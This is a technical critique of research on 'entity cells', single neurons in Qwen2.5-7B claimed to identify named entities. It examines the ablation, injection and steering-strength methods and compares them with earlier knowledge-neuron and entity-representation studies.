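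If a neuron has little effect on the model's output, silencing it will leave other knowledge intact. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares methods for finding neurons behind particular pieces of knowledge. The method with the least effect on other knowledge was also less effective at suppressing its target. A useful threshold would therefore have to combine the loss for the target with the loss for the controls.

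Even with all these controls, the amnesia could have more than one explanation. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened Gemma's feature for unknown entities, the model refused to answer a question about LeBron James. Reversing an entity cell might likewise make a famous name register as unfamiliar, so that later layers stop retrieving facts about it. The scores are compatible with this, since the retention score reaches zero when the correct answer is as unlikely as it is for an unseen name. Reversing a general familiarity neuron would have affected answers about Trump too, but the reversed vector from an Obama neuron could still activate a signal for unknown names. Measuring the features for unknown entities during the ablation would show whether this happens.

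### Knowledge neurons

Researchers had a similar debate in earlier work on single neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express individual facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They used BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence using the words on both sides. The version they tested has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each.

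To score a neuron, they gradually raised its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\beta \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\beta$$

They did this for several phrasings of the same fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the best one, then kept only those that recurred across most phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the last layers.

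Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When they zeroed neurons chosen only for high activation, the probability fell by just 1.5%. This shows that, at least in BERT, high activation is a poor predictor of a neuron's effect on the answer. The entity-cell study lacks this kind of control.

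But the 29% drop partly follows from how they chose the neurons. Since only one neuron changes in the formula, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the drop in probability when that neuron is set to zero. They therefore selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability, then tested whether removing them lowers it. Yona and colleagues avoid this circularity because their stability score doesn't use the model's answers.

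Other results from the BERT study are harder to explain by how the neurons were selected. Dai and colleagues tried to replace facts by changing the knowledge neurons' output vectors. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they changed the same number of random neurons.

Knowledge neurons differ from entity cells in what activates them. Dai and colleagues compared web texts that mention both names in a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with texts that mention only the first. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 for the first group and 0.019 for the second. Dai and colleagues measured activation at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, whereas Yona and colleagues measure it at the name. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.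 So these neurons are related to the type of fact as well as the particular fact, and they don't respond to an entity whenever its name appears.

### Grammar neurons and failed edits

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and looked for neurons that help it choose between "those" and "that". The search found one neuron for plural words and another for singular ones, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that the search had not used, such as "several" and "both". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually appears with plural nouns but can go with a singular one.

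Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect patterns in how words occur together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge. Their results do show that finding a few influential neurons for a fact is not evidence that facts are stored in a special way, since the same method finds such neurons for a grammatical rule. The entity-cell study needs a similar comparison, such as reversing the top neuron for "bread" and asking the model what bread is made of. If this harms the model's answers about bread as much as reversing the Obama neuron harms its answers about Obama, the neurons are not specific to named entities.

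They also found that shifts in probability rarely changed the model's output. Setting the grammar neurons to zero reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, they cite tests by other researchers in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The retention score also measures probability, so it doesn't show how often an ablation changes the model's answer.

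Niu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which found a mismatch between where causal tracing locates facts and how well edits work there. If researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that tracing did not identify, a successful edit is not good evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Niu and colleagues add that edits can be one-sided. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model named Rome as the capital but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

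Researchers still disagree about this evidence. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites Dai and colleagues' work among studies that give strong evidence that MLP blocks store facts. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses Dai and colleagues' attribution method to find neurons related to social bias.

### Influence without storage

The strongest form of the objection that a neuron can influence an answer without storing the fact comes from Balogh's (2026) *Darkness Visible*, a study of GPT-2 Small. Balogh applied the knowledge-neuron method to the model's last MLP block, using 20 factual prompts, and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. Neurons that store facts should have differed from prompt to prompt, since the answers included "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au".

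Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh argues that these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the", and that removing them lets through a factual signal that attention has already supplied. He compares them to highway signs, because changing a sign can redirect traffic but the destination isn't stored in it. In a small test, he also copied the top neurons' activations from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another, but this didn't transfer the first country's capital in any of the five cases.

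The 8-point rise is puzzling because, under the formula that Dai and colleagues use, setting one neuron with a high positive score to zero lowers the answer's probability. Setting 20 neurons to zero together can raise it only if they interact strongly or if the ranking includes neurons with large negative scores. If the ranking does include such neurons, the experiment removed neurons that had been lowering the correct answer's probability, which is weak evidence about the neurons that raise it. This problem doesn't affect the finding that the same eight neurons recur.

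The study also covers only the last layer of a small model. Balogh found no comparable structure in the earlier layers and accepts previous evidence that MLP blocks in the middle layers promote correct attributes. He leaves open whether the knowledge neurons in BERT store facts. His results therefore don't apply directly to the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but they show that a neuron can strongly affect a factual answer without being specific to the fact.

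Entity cells avoid some of this criticism. The 200 entities have 197 different top neurons, so the search isn't returning the same general-purpose neurons for every name. Reversing the Obama neuron makes the correct answers less likely, whereas removing Balogh's neurons made them more likely. Yona and colleagues also describe the cells as giving the model access to facts it stores elsewhere, so they don't need to show that a cell contains Obama's birthplace.

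On this account, "amnesia" is a loose description, because the facts should still be in the model. The neuron should be inactive when a question describes Obama without naming him, such as "Who became US president in 2009?", so reversing its activation shouldn't stop the model from answering "Obama". That result would support the idea that the neuron controls access to the facts from the name and doesn't store them.

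Calling the neurons access points doesn't solve the problem with reversal, however. A reversed neuron can block access to facts that the model would have retrieved without it. If the model still recalls facts about Obama at $\alpha = 0$, the neuron is at most one of several ways the model retrieves them.

Yona and colleagues' definition of an entity cell also requires the neuron to write a representation of its entity, and silencing a neuron can't establish that it does. The Obama neuron might instead write a signal that a familiar name is complete. If later layers need that signal to retrieve anything, reversing the signal would cause the same loss. To find out what the neuron writes, a researcher has to activate it in a prompt that doesn't contain the name.

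## Whether activating the neuron can replace the name

Yona and colleagues test whether activating a single neuron at X in the question "Who is the spouse of X?", where X could be anyone, makes the model answer as if the question had named Barack Obama. They call this method injection. A neuron that only marks names as familiar should fail the test, because familiarity alone would not lead the model to answer "Michelle".

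### The procedure

The spouse question is only an illustration, as the experiment itself uses questions from PopQA. For each question, the researchers take these steps:

1. Ask the question with the real name and record the probability of the correct answer's first token.
2. Replace the name with X and record the same probability again.
3. Run the prompt with X once more, but stop at the layer that contains the entity's neuron. At X, set all the neurons in that layer to their average activations over many entities.
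4. Push the one neuron away from its average, towards its value at the entity's name, and let the later layers run as usual.

The averages make X resemble a generic name, with almost nothing to single out Obama. The push in step 4 sets the neuron's activation to

$$a_j = m_j + \alpha\,(v_j - m_j)$$

where $m_j$ is the neuron's average over entities, $v_j$ is its activation at Obama's name and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. If the average is 0.1 and the value at Obama's name is 2.5, then $\alpha = 1$ sets the activation to 2.5, as if the name were there. At $\alpha = 8$ it is 19.3, and at $\alpha = 200$ it is 480.1.

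The first control stops after step 3, to measure how often the model can guess the answer from the question and a generic name. The second activates a different entity's neuron, such as Trump's, to test whether any strong activation at X would work.

### What the counts measure

The researchers ran this test on the 131 trustworthy cells and their 262 questions. The model can answer 109 of these questions when it has the real name. When the researchers replaced the name with X and injected the right neuron, a correct first token was in the top five for 69 of those 109 questions (63.3%), compared with 2 (1.8%) for each control.

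The difference is large, and the controls show that neither the wording of the question nor an arbitrary disturbance at the position of X is enough to produce the right answer. The neurons' outputs evidently differ from entity to entity.

Yona and colleagues also count successes by entity, in two ways:

| What they counted | Total | One neuron | Several neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities with a question the model can answer | 79 | 41 (52%) | 42 (53%) |
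| All entities with a trustworthy cell | 131 | 74 (56%) | 75 (57%) |

The 109 questions cover 79 entities. The model can answer both questions for 30 of them and one question for the other 49. The success rate is lower by entity than by question, which suggests that one answer in the top five wasn't enough for an entity to count as a success. If one had been enough, 28 of the 30 entities with two questions would have succeeded on both, but at most 13 of the 49 with one question would have succeeded.

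The count out of 131 includes the 52 remaining entities, for which the model could answer neither question even with the name. It is based on a relative probability:

$$\text{RelProb} = \frac{p_{\text{injected}}}{p_{\text{name}}}$$

An entity passes if this ratio is at least 0.30 and exceeds the ratios for both the uninjected prompt and the wrong neuron by at least 0.05. The rule doesn't require the correct token to be likely, even with the real name. If its probability is 2% with the real name, 0.6% with the right neuron and 0.5% in both comparisons, the ratios are 0.30 and 0.25, so the entity passes because of a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The rule can also be too strict. If injection gives the correct token a probability of 25%, that token may well be the most likely one, but the entity fails if the probability with the name was 90%.

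The abstract claims that activating a single neuron is enough to recover correct knowledge for "most entities". Both counts support this only narrowly. If two of the 41 successful entities had failed, fewer than half of the 79 would have succeeded. The injection results also cover only the trustworthy set, which leaves out the 69 entities whose neurons failed the ablation test. Some of those might have succeeded too, but the researchers have shown that one neuron is enough for at most 74 of the original 200 entities, or 37%.

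Leaving out the 69 neurons that failed the ablation test also makes injection a less independent test than it seems. Injection adds the same vector that ablation subtracts, so a neuron that passes one test will often pass the other, whether or not it is the model's main way of identifying the entity. Injecting those 69 neurons too would show how much the two tests overlap.

### How hard the researchers push

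The most important weakness is how Yona and colleagues choose the strength of the push, $\alpha$. For each entity, they try nine values (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200) and report the best result, which they acknowledge may be optimistic.

Having nine attempts can't explain the whole effect. If each attempt had a 1.8% chance of success, as in the controls, nine independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 15% of cases, far below 63.3%. But the comparison with another entity's neuron is fair only if that neuron is also tested nine times and its best result is used.

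The size of the larger pushes is harder to dismiss. Compared with the average state, injection changes the residual stream by

$$\alpha\,(v_j - m_j)\, w^{\text{out}}_j$$

At $\alpha = 200$, the later layers receive 200 times the signal by which this neuron normally distinguishes Obama from an average name. If that signal is normally 1% as long as the stream's vector, the amplified signal is twice as long as the vector. The model rescales the stream before each block, which shrinks most of what was already at that position, so the later layers receive little besides the direction the neuron writes.

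If the model still answers correctly, later layers must be able to retrieve facts about Obama from the direction the neuron writes. But the neuron might normally write so weakly in that direction that the model relies on other neurons to identify him. Only success at or near $\alpha = 1$ would show that the neuron's normal contribution is enough.

The strong push also makes the comparison between one neuron and several less informative. Yona and colleagues injected the five highest-ranked neurons in the layer together, which added only one success to either count. This is weak evidence for a single cell over a distributed code, because at $\alpha = 4$ a neuron that normally supplies only a quarter of the signal can supply all of it alone. The comparison would be informative at $\alpha = 1$, where one neuron cannot make up for the rest, but it would still miss neurons in other layers. It is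 plausible that neurons share the task in this way, since Arora and colleagues found that small sets of neurons in a Llama model handle steps such as getting from a city to its state, and that steering these sets changes the model's answer.

### States the model never enters

Even at $\alpha = 1$, the state at X is artificial, because one neuron has its value for Obama while all the others in the layer have average values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example of how such mixtures can produce unnatural states. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre.

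This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It can also activate pathways that the model doesn't use on ordinary text, so that the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues raise this concern about experiments that multiply features by up to 15. Five of the nine values of $\alpha$ are larger than 15.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later neurons, using four models including Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded the range of each later neuron's activation in ordinary runs that produced the same output, then repeated each intervention while keeping those neurons within their ranges. If the model's preference for the answer shrank, that preference had depended on unusual activity. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions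 depended heavily on such activity, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B.

That is reassuring about milder interventions, but Liu and Chen scaled theirs by a factor of five at most, and their tasks concerned pronouns and grammar. Their check also almost never detects unusual combinations of activations that are each within their normal range. Still, a researcher could easily adapt the check to injection by keeping the later neurons' activations within the ranges they have when the prompt contains Obama's name and seeing whether the model still answers "Michelle".

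### Right answers by association

The scoring uses only the first token of the answer, which can make a result seem better than it is. For example, "United" counts as correct whether the answer is the United States or the United Kingdom. PopQA also accepts any of several names for many answers.

Association is a more serious problem, because a vector related to Obama might make "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic" all more likely, whatever the question. "Michelle" could then reach the top five for the spouse question without the model retrieving who his spouse is. The controls don't rule this out, because another entity's neuron would promote words associated with that entity instead. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect this kind of priming.

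In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried using four neurons from a public catalogue to change how a fictional character replies to text messages. The neuron labelled "Partner" inserted words such as "partner" into the replies but did not give the character the attitude they wanted. If they had scored the replies by looking for related words, they might have counted this as a success.

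A researcher could separate retrieval from association by asking different questions about the same entity. With Obama's neuron injected, "Michelle" should be likely after a question about X's spouse and unlikely after one about X's mother or birthplace. The control with the wrong neuron could be a second test. If Trump's neuron makes the model answer "Melania" to the spouse question, that would be good evidence that each neuron identifies its own entity. Letting the model write its whole answer would also resolve cases like "United".

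### A fixed push on new questions

There is good reason to adjust the strength of the injection for each entity. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses what happens when a researcher adds a vector to a model's internal state with increasing strength. For a simplified model, the paper proves that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that the strength at which it peaks depends on the context. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions. A single strength for all entities could therefore be too weak for some and too strong for others, which would make injection look less effective than it is.

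The problem is that Yona and colleagues choose the activation strength on the same questions they use to measure success. They could instead choose it on one question about an entity and score the model on another. This would also test whether the same activation lets the model recall different facts, as it should if the neuron identifies the entity. Only 30 entities in the present data have two answerable questions, so this test would need more questions per entity.

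The other option is to fix the injection strength $\alpha$ in advance, which Yona and colleagues call an important next step. The most informative value is $\alpha = 1$. If injection still worked for most entities at that strength, the case for entity cells would be much stronger. Failure would be less conclusive, because the neuron might be essential but work only together with other neurons that are inactive in the average state.

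Chawla and Dhiman use another kind of fixed push, which makes different neurons comparable. To test a neuron in the model Qwen3.5-4B, they change its activation by

$$\Delta a_j = d \cdot \frac{\bar r}{\lVert w^{\text{out}}_j \rVert}$$

where $\bar r$ is the typical length of the residual stream's vector after that layer. The neuron then adds a vector whose length is $d$ times the typical length, however long its own written vector is. Since $\alpha$ multiplies a different activation and a different written vector for each entity, two neurons with the same $\alpha$ may receive very different pushes.

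Their neuron was supposed to make the character more distant. They tested it with $d = 0.3$ on nine messages they had not used to find it, and compared it with three random neurons from the same layer, pushed equally hard. Three language models, which were not shown which neuron had been pushed, rated the replies for distance from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 2.6 to 3.0 for the chosen neuron, 1.2 to 2.0 for the random ones and about 1.1 with no push. In another experiment, at $d = 0.5$, the replies became vaguer rather than more distant.

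This design is also flawed, because Chawla and Dhiman had chosen the neuron and the strength in earlier exploratory rounds. But it shows that the injection results for entities lack a measure of how large the successful pushes were relative to the stream's length. Pushes of a few per cent of that length could plausibly imitate a name, while pushes several times that length would mostly be evidence about the direction of the written vector.

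### Changing the answer about Obama's spouse

Yona and colleagues also describe a single attempt to change one fact about Obama while preserving others. They added a vector $\delta$ to the model's state at the last token of his name, in the layer where they had found his neuron. The vector began as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusted it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_a L_a + \lambda_p L_p + \lambda_2 \lVert \delta \rVert$$

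The first term, $L_a$, falls as the model becomes more likely to give a chosen new name in four prompts about his wife. The second, $L_p$, falls as the model becomes more likely to answer six other prompts correctly, about his birthplace, party, presidency, daughters, vice president and book. The last term keeps the vector short, and the three weights $\lambda$ balance the terms. The resulting vector changed the model's answer about his wife.

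The optimised vector's success is much weaker evidence about the neuron than injection is. Injection adjusts only one number, because a neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector. Optimisation adjusts 3,584 numbers, and the resulting vector can point in any direction, including directions that Obama's neuron never writes. Its success shows that a change at this position can influence the answer, as expected from earlier work by Meng, Bau and colleagues, who edited a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. The same optimisation might work equally well in a layer without a candidate neuron, and testing this would be a simple control.

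An entity cell would also be poorly suited to this edit. If the neuron identifies Obama, changing its activation should affect the model's answers about his spouse, birthplace and party together. To change only the answer about his spouse, the vector has to carry information about that relation as well as the person's identity.

The evaluation is also narrow because it uses the same ten prompts that the researchers used to optimise the vector. With 3,584 numbers to adjust, gradient descent may have found a solution that works only for those prompts. Trying the vector on new wordings of the spouse question and on questions about other facts about Obama would test this.

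Optimisation also makes it more likely that an intervention succeeds through an unnatural route. Liu and Chen added artificial pathways to models, designed to stay inactive on all their test prompts, then used gradient descent to find a direction that would switch the model's answer between "he" and "she". In Qwen2.5-7B, when the pathways relied on visibly unusual activity in later neurons, 95% to 100% of the successful switches went mainly through them. This shows that gradient descent will use such a route if it is easier than the model's own mechanism, though the pathways were artificial, so the result doesn't show how common these routes are in ordinary models. The vector that changed Obama's spouse came from the same kind of search.

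## Whether the neuron responds to the entity or to its spelling

In almost all text, the words "Barack Obama" refer to the same man, so a neuron that detects those words and a neuron that detects the man are active in the same places. Both could pass the ablation and injection tests. Reversing either neuron's activation would disrupt the model's ability to identify the subject of the question, and activating either one would have much the same effect as putting the name back.

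A neuron that detects an entity and one that detects a string behave differently only when names and entities don't match one to one. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. In variability, one entity has several names, such as "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation". In ambiguity, several entities share a name, so "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle. An entity detector should ignore a change of spelling and react to a change of entity, while a string detector should do the opposite. Yona and colleagues tested variability for three entities but report no test of ambiguity.

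### Three entities under other names

For each of the three, they rewrote the name, left the rest of the English prompt as it was, and ran the search again to see whether the same neuron still ranked first:

| Entity | What changed | Top neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Spelling and phrasing | L2-N10941 for most variants |
| FBI | Acronym or full form | L2-N11955 for both |
| Paris | Language and script | L1-N231 |

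Two searches over 530,432 neurons would almost never pick the same one by chance. But a neuron that detects part of the name rather than the entity can explain some of the matches.

The Obama variants are the weakest evidence. The researchers measure the activation at the last token, which a misspelling like "Barak Obama" leaves unchanged. A neuron that detects only the surname could therefore rank first for "Barak Obama", "President Obama" and "B. Obama". A variant that changes the surname is a better test, because the tokenizer probably splits the changed name into unfamiliar pieces. The same neuron ranked first for most variants, but not all. If the exceptions are mainly variants that change the surname, the neuron depends on the surname's token.

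Sakata and colleagues' measure of variability gives an idea of how demanding each change is. For two names $m_1$ and $m_2$, it is

$$\frac{L(m_1, m_2)}{\max(|m_1|, |m_2|)}$$

where $L$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other, and the denominator is the length of the longer name. "Barak Obama" differs from "Barack Obama" by one letter in twelve characters, which gives 0.08. "FBI" and its full form score 0.90, and "Paris" and its Chinese name score 1, the maximum. In the models that Sakata and colleagues studied, entities became noticeably harder to identify above 0.8, so the FBI and Paris results are in the difficult range.

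A neuron that detects a single string could not produce the FBI result, because the two forms end in different tokens, "FBI" and "Investigation". But a neuron for law enforcement might be active at both, and the search doesn't penalise a neuron for responding to other things. Testing L2-N11955 on "CIA" and India's "Central Bureau of Investigation" would show whether it is specific to the FBI. Yona and colleagues' list of ablation results doesn't include this neuron, because the FBI is not one of the entities in PopQA-200.

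The Paris result is the most striking of the three because the neuron is in layer 1. Only two attention blocks and one MLP block come before it, so the model has done little computation that could link words in different scripts to the same city. But words with the same meaning appear in similar contexts across languages, so training may already have given "Paris" and its Chinese equivalent similar embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. A neuron that detects the direction they share would then respond to both. It would be tracking something more general than a string, but the similarity it responds to would exist before any layer ran. Comparing the embeddings directly would show how much of the result this explains.

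A neuron could also respond to a learned list of spellings. It takes the dot product of its input weights with the incoming vector, so several unrelated tokens can activate it if each one's vector points partly in the direction of those weights. Such a neuron would pass every test with names that are common in the training data but fail on a new misspelling that the model as a whole still links to the right entity. It is not obvious that early layers can handle new misspellings, since Ferrando and colleagues found that the one extra letter in "Michael Joordan" was enough to activate the feature for unknown entities in the Gemma models.

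The results are also limited because ranking first doesn't show how strongly the neuron responds. If its normalised activations averaged 13 at the usual spelling and 5 at a misspelling, with the same spread of 1, its score would fall from 169 to 25. The neuron would still count as a perfect match if no other neuron scored above 25. Yona and colleagues also repeated the search but not the ablation. Asking about Obama under a different spelling while reversing L2-N10941 would show whether the model also relies on the neuron for that spelling.

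The paper uses the three entities as showcases and doesn't report how often the match holds across all 200. The three are also famous (an American president, an agency and a capital), and their names are among those a model has seen in the most variants.

### Names that end in the same word

Yona and colleagues' list of top neurons allows a broader comparison, which they don't make. The only entities that share a neuron are three pairs whose names end in the same word ("Troy", "Madrid" and "Japan"). Of the 19,900 possible pairs, only one other shares a last word, Mexico and New Mexico, and those two have different top neurons.

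| Last word of the two names | Pairs | Pairs that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 4 | 3 |
| Different | 19,896 | 0 |

Most entities with different last words are unrelated, so both readings predict different neurons for them. Closely related entities whose names end differently are a more useful comparison. China and the "Republic of China 1912–1949" have different neurons, although they are related in much the same way as Japan and the Empire of Japan. Jesus and "Jesus in Islam" also have different neurons, although both names refer to the same man. Two entities in this list usually share a neuron if their names end in the same word, but being related is not enough. Four pairs are a small sample, but the pattern fits what we would expect if the neurons depend heavily on the last word.

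The prompts make this more likely. The prompt for the city is "The reputation of Troy", and the prompt for the woman is "The reputation of Helen of Troy". Both end in "of Troy", so a neuron in layer 2 that depends mostly on the last two tokens would receive almost the same input from each. The same applies to prompts ending in "of Japan", and "de Madrid" is close to "of Madrid". But in "New Mexico", the distinguishing word comes directly before the last one, where early attention can most easily pick it up.

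These pairs can also be read in a way that is more favourable to entity cells. The word "Troy" in "Helen of Troy" refers to the city, just as "Madrid" in the name of the football club refers to Madrid, so an entity cell for Troy should be active at that word even though the whole name refers to somebody else. "New Mexico" doesn't contain a reference to the country in this way, and it has its own neuron. The ablation results also fit this reading, since the shared neuron passed the filter for Troy but not for Helen, whom the model presumably recognises in some other way.

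Testing "Real Madrid" could help decide between these explanations. It refers to the city as clearly as "Atlético de Madrid" does, but its distinguishing word comes directly before "Madrid", as "New" does in "New Mexico". If the Madrid neuron also ranks first for "Real Madrid", that would support the idea that it responds to the city in the club's name. If a different neuron ranks first, that would suggest that the other pairs share a neuron because early attention hasn't yet brought in information from the more distant word. Either way, the search has not found a neuron specific to Helen.

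New York and New York City do not share a neuron, but this is little evidence that the model separates the state from the city, because it follows almost automatically from where the researchers measure. They read the activation at "York" for one name and at "City" for the other. The model's computation at "York" doesn't depend on later tokens, so in the same prompt, the neuron for New York is exactly as active at "York" in "New York City" as it is in "New York" alone.

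The same applies whenever one name begins another. The neuron for the prophet Muhammad must also be active at the first word of "Muhammad Ali" if the text before it is the same, because its activation there cannot depend on the words that follow. An early neuron can therefore at best represent the most likely bearer of the name so far, and later tokens must be able to override it.

### Titles that are ordinary words

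When a title is an everyday word, the search prompts barely indicate which meaning is intended. "The importance of Friends", for example, is more naturally about friendship than about the television series. Still, the top neurons for *Friends* (L5-N9314), *Up* (L2-N14580) and the Pixar film *Cars* (L1-N18321) all passed the automated checks.

The list contains 24 works whose titles are a single everyday word, such as *Frozen*, *Lost* and *Seven*. Fifteen of their neurons (63%) count as trustworthy, compared with 54% for people and 66% for the whole list. If the checks picked out neurons for particular entities, one would expect neurons found with such ambiguous prompts to do worse than neurons for people with distinctive names.

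A simpler explanation is that the neuron for *Cars* represents the word, perhaps only in its capitalised form. The model has to read that word to answer a question about the film's director. Reversing the neuron would remove or distort the signal that the word is "Cars", so the model couldn't identify the film, even if the neuron is just as active in a sentence about traffic. The ablation test can't distinguish these explanations because it includes questions about the film but none about ordinary cars. A simple control would be to reverse the neuron and ask how many wheels most cars have, with "Cars" capitalised.

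Some names of people and places are also ambiguous. The list includes David, Paul, Peter and Prince, each with one trustworthy neuron, but the search prompts don't specify which David or Paul. "The reputation of Prince" could refer to the musician or, less naturally, to a royal. The list also includes Georgia, whose neuron is L1-N12233, and the prompts don't establish whether "Georgia" means the country or the American state. The neuron may respond to both, or the model may default to one without context, and the search result would be the same either way.

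### What the vector at the last token contains

Sakata and colleagues studied ambiguity and variability directly, but in whole vectors rather than single neurons. They used sentences in which people had labeled the entity each mention refers to, and compared the vectors at each mention's last token in five models, including Llama-2 7B. If a model identifies entities, the vectors for mentions of Joe Biden should be close together, however the text refers to him, and away from the vectors for mentions of other people.

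Their score works much like precision and recall. Suppose that the region around the average Biden vector contains ten mentions and that eight of them really are Biden, out of 16 Biden mentions in the data. The first share is 0.8 and the second is 0.5. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

A score of 1 would mean that the region contains every Biden mention and nothing else.

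The models did well on both problems. Their best layers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguity, averaged over its different levels, and between 0.66 and 0.8 on variability. Their ability to handle variability had clear limits, though. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also played as Taugrés, a name that shares almost no letters with its usual one. Static word vectors, which don't take context into account, did much worse than the language models.

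This ability develops over several layers. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, and the score for variable names rose from 0.3 to 0.81. Mentions of the two Georgias were mixed at layer 0 and clearly separate by layer 8. Across the models, the separation was best about a fifth of the way through the layers.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a fifth of the way through is around layer 5 or 6, but 172 of its 200 top neurons are in layers 0 to 3. If Qwen follows a similar pattern, most of the candidate neurons act before the model has finished determining which entity an ambiguous name refers to. They could still identify entities with distinctive names, which need less context. The comparison is only approximate because Qwen was not among the five models.

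Sakata and colleagues also repeated each sentence and measured the mention in the second copy, when the model had already processed the words that follow it in the first. A bare name in one of Yona and colleagues' short prompts has far less context, so an early neuron would probably distinguish the two Georgias less well in the entity-cell experiments than these scores suggest.

Most of the information about an entity's identity fits into very few dimensions. After Sakata and colleagues reduced Llama-2 7B's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 20, the F1 score was still 0.90, 3% lower than with the full vectors. They used the entity labels to choose the 20 directions, so the result shows that these directions are enough to read out most of the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

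Twenty directions are far too few for each entity to have its own, so the residual stream has to represent each entity as a combination of directions that many entities share. This shared code is compatible with a dedicated neuron for each famous name, because each such entity cell could write one particular combination to the stream. Even if the value along each direction could only be positive or negative, there would be $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. The code is also compatible with having no dedicated neurons, so it doesn't settle whether entity cells exist.

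Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether the vector at a name's last token also keeps the name's spelling by trying to recover the exact name from it. They inserted that vector into the model together with a second vector trained to make the model write out the name. They used Pythia and Phi models and names from news articles. Most of the names had two or more tokens.

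The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and 93% when they were also given the original text to copy from. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not generally store the whole mention, and they question the assumption that it captures the full meaning of the name.

The numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. An entity detector would write the same vector for "NYC" and "New York City", so nobody could tell from the vector which name the text had used. We would therefore expect the spelling to be lost if the model replaced it with an identity. Morand and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring counts "New York City" as an error when the original was "NYC", and they found that the wrong answers were usually close in meaning to the right ones. Sorting those errors into other names for the same entity and names for related entities would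 be a much better test of whether the vector encodes identity than the rate of exact matches.

They also found that the model reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences used in place of names, so it doesn't simply store whatever came before. A name's frequency in a large collection of web text and other documents mattered more than its number of tokens. Both results agree with the detokenization studies, in which familiar sequences get their own representation, but they would also fit a model with dedicated neurons for frequent names. The success rate was highest in the middle layers, well after the layers where most of the candidate neurons are.

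For roughly a third of the names, the last token did not contain enough information to reproduce the name. Some of that information may remain at earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it later. A search that reads only the last token would miss any neurons that respond at those earlier tokens.

Early layers also mark where names begin and end, whichever entity they refer to. Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025), in *ToMMeR*, trained a small classifier to find mentions using only the vectors from one layer of an unmodified language model. It compares the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ of two tokens by the score

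$$m_{ij} = \cos(W_Q z_i,\; W_K z_j)$$

where the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned. A high score means that the two tokens probably belong to the same name. The classifier combines these scores with a number for the last token and one for the token after it, so it can use the fact that "City" follows "New York", which no neuron at "York" can.

The classifier has only 274,000 parameters, which suggests that the language model already encodes most of the information the classifier needs. Using layer 6 of the 16-layer model Llama-3.2-1B, it found 93% of the labelled mentions across 13 English datasets. It found 85% in Spanish, 87% in French and 91% in German, but only 41% in Chinese. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in tokenization and to Llama's focus on English.

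ToMMeR shows that the model detects that a stretch of text is a name, not whose name it is. Such a signal can make a string detector look more like an entity detector. Suppose a neuron combines a signal for the token "Obama" with the signal that a name has just ended. It would respond strongly after "Barack Obama" and more weakly where "Obama" is part of a longer word or a web address. That looks like sensitivity to the person, but the neuron would respond just as strongly to "Michelle Obama". Neuron 0.2946 in GPT-2 Small, which is active for many familiar word pairs, shows that early neurons can combine information in roughly this way.

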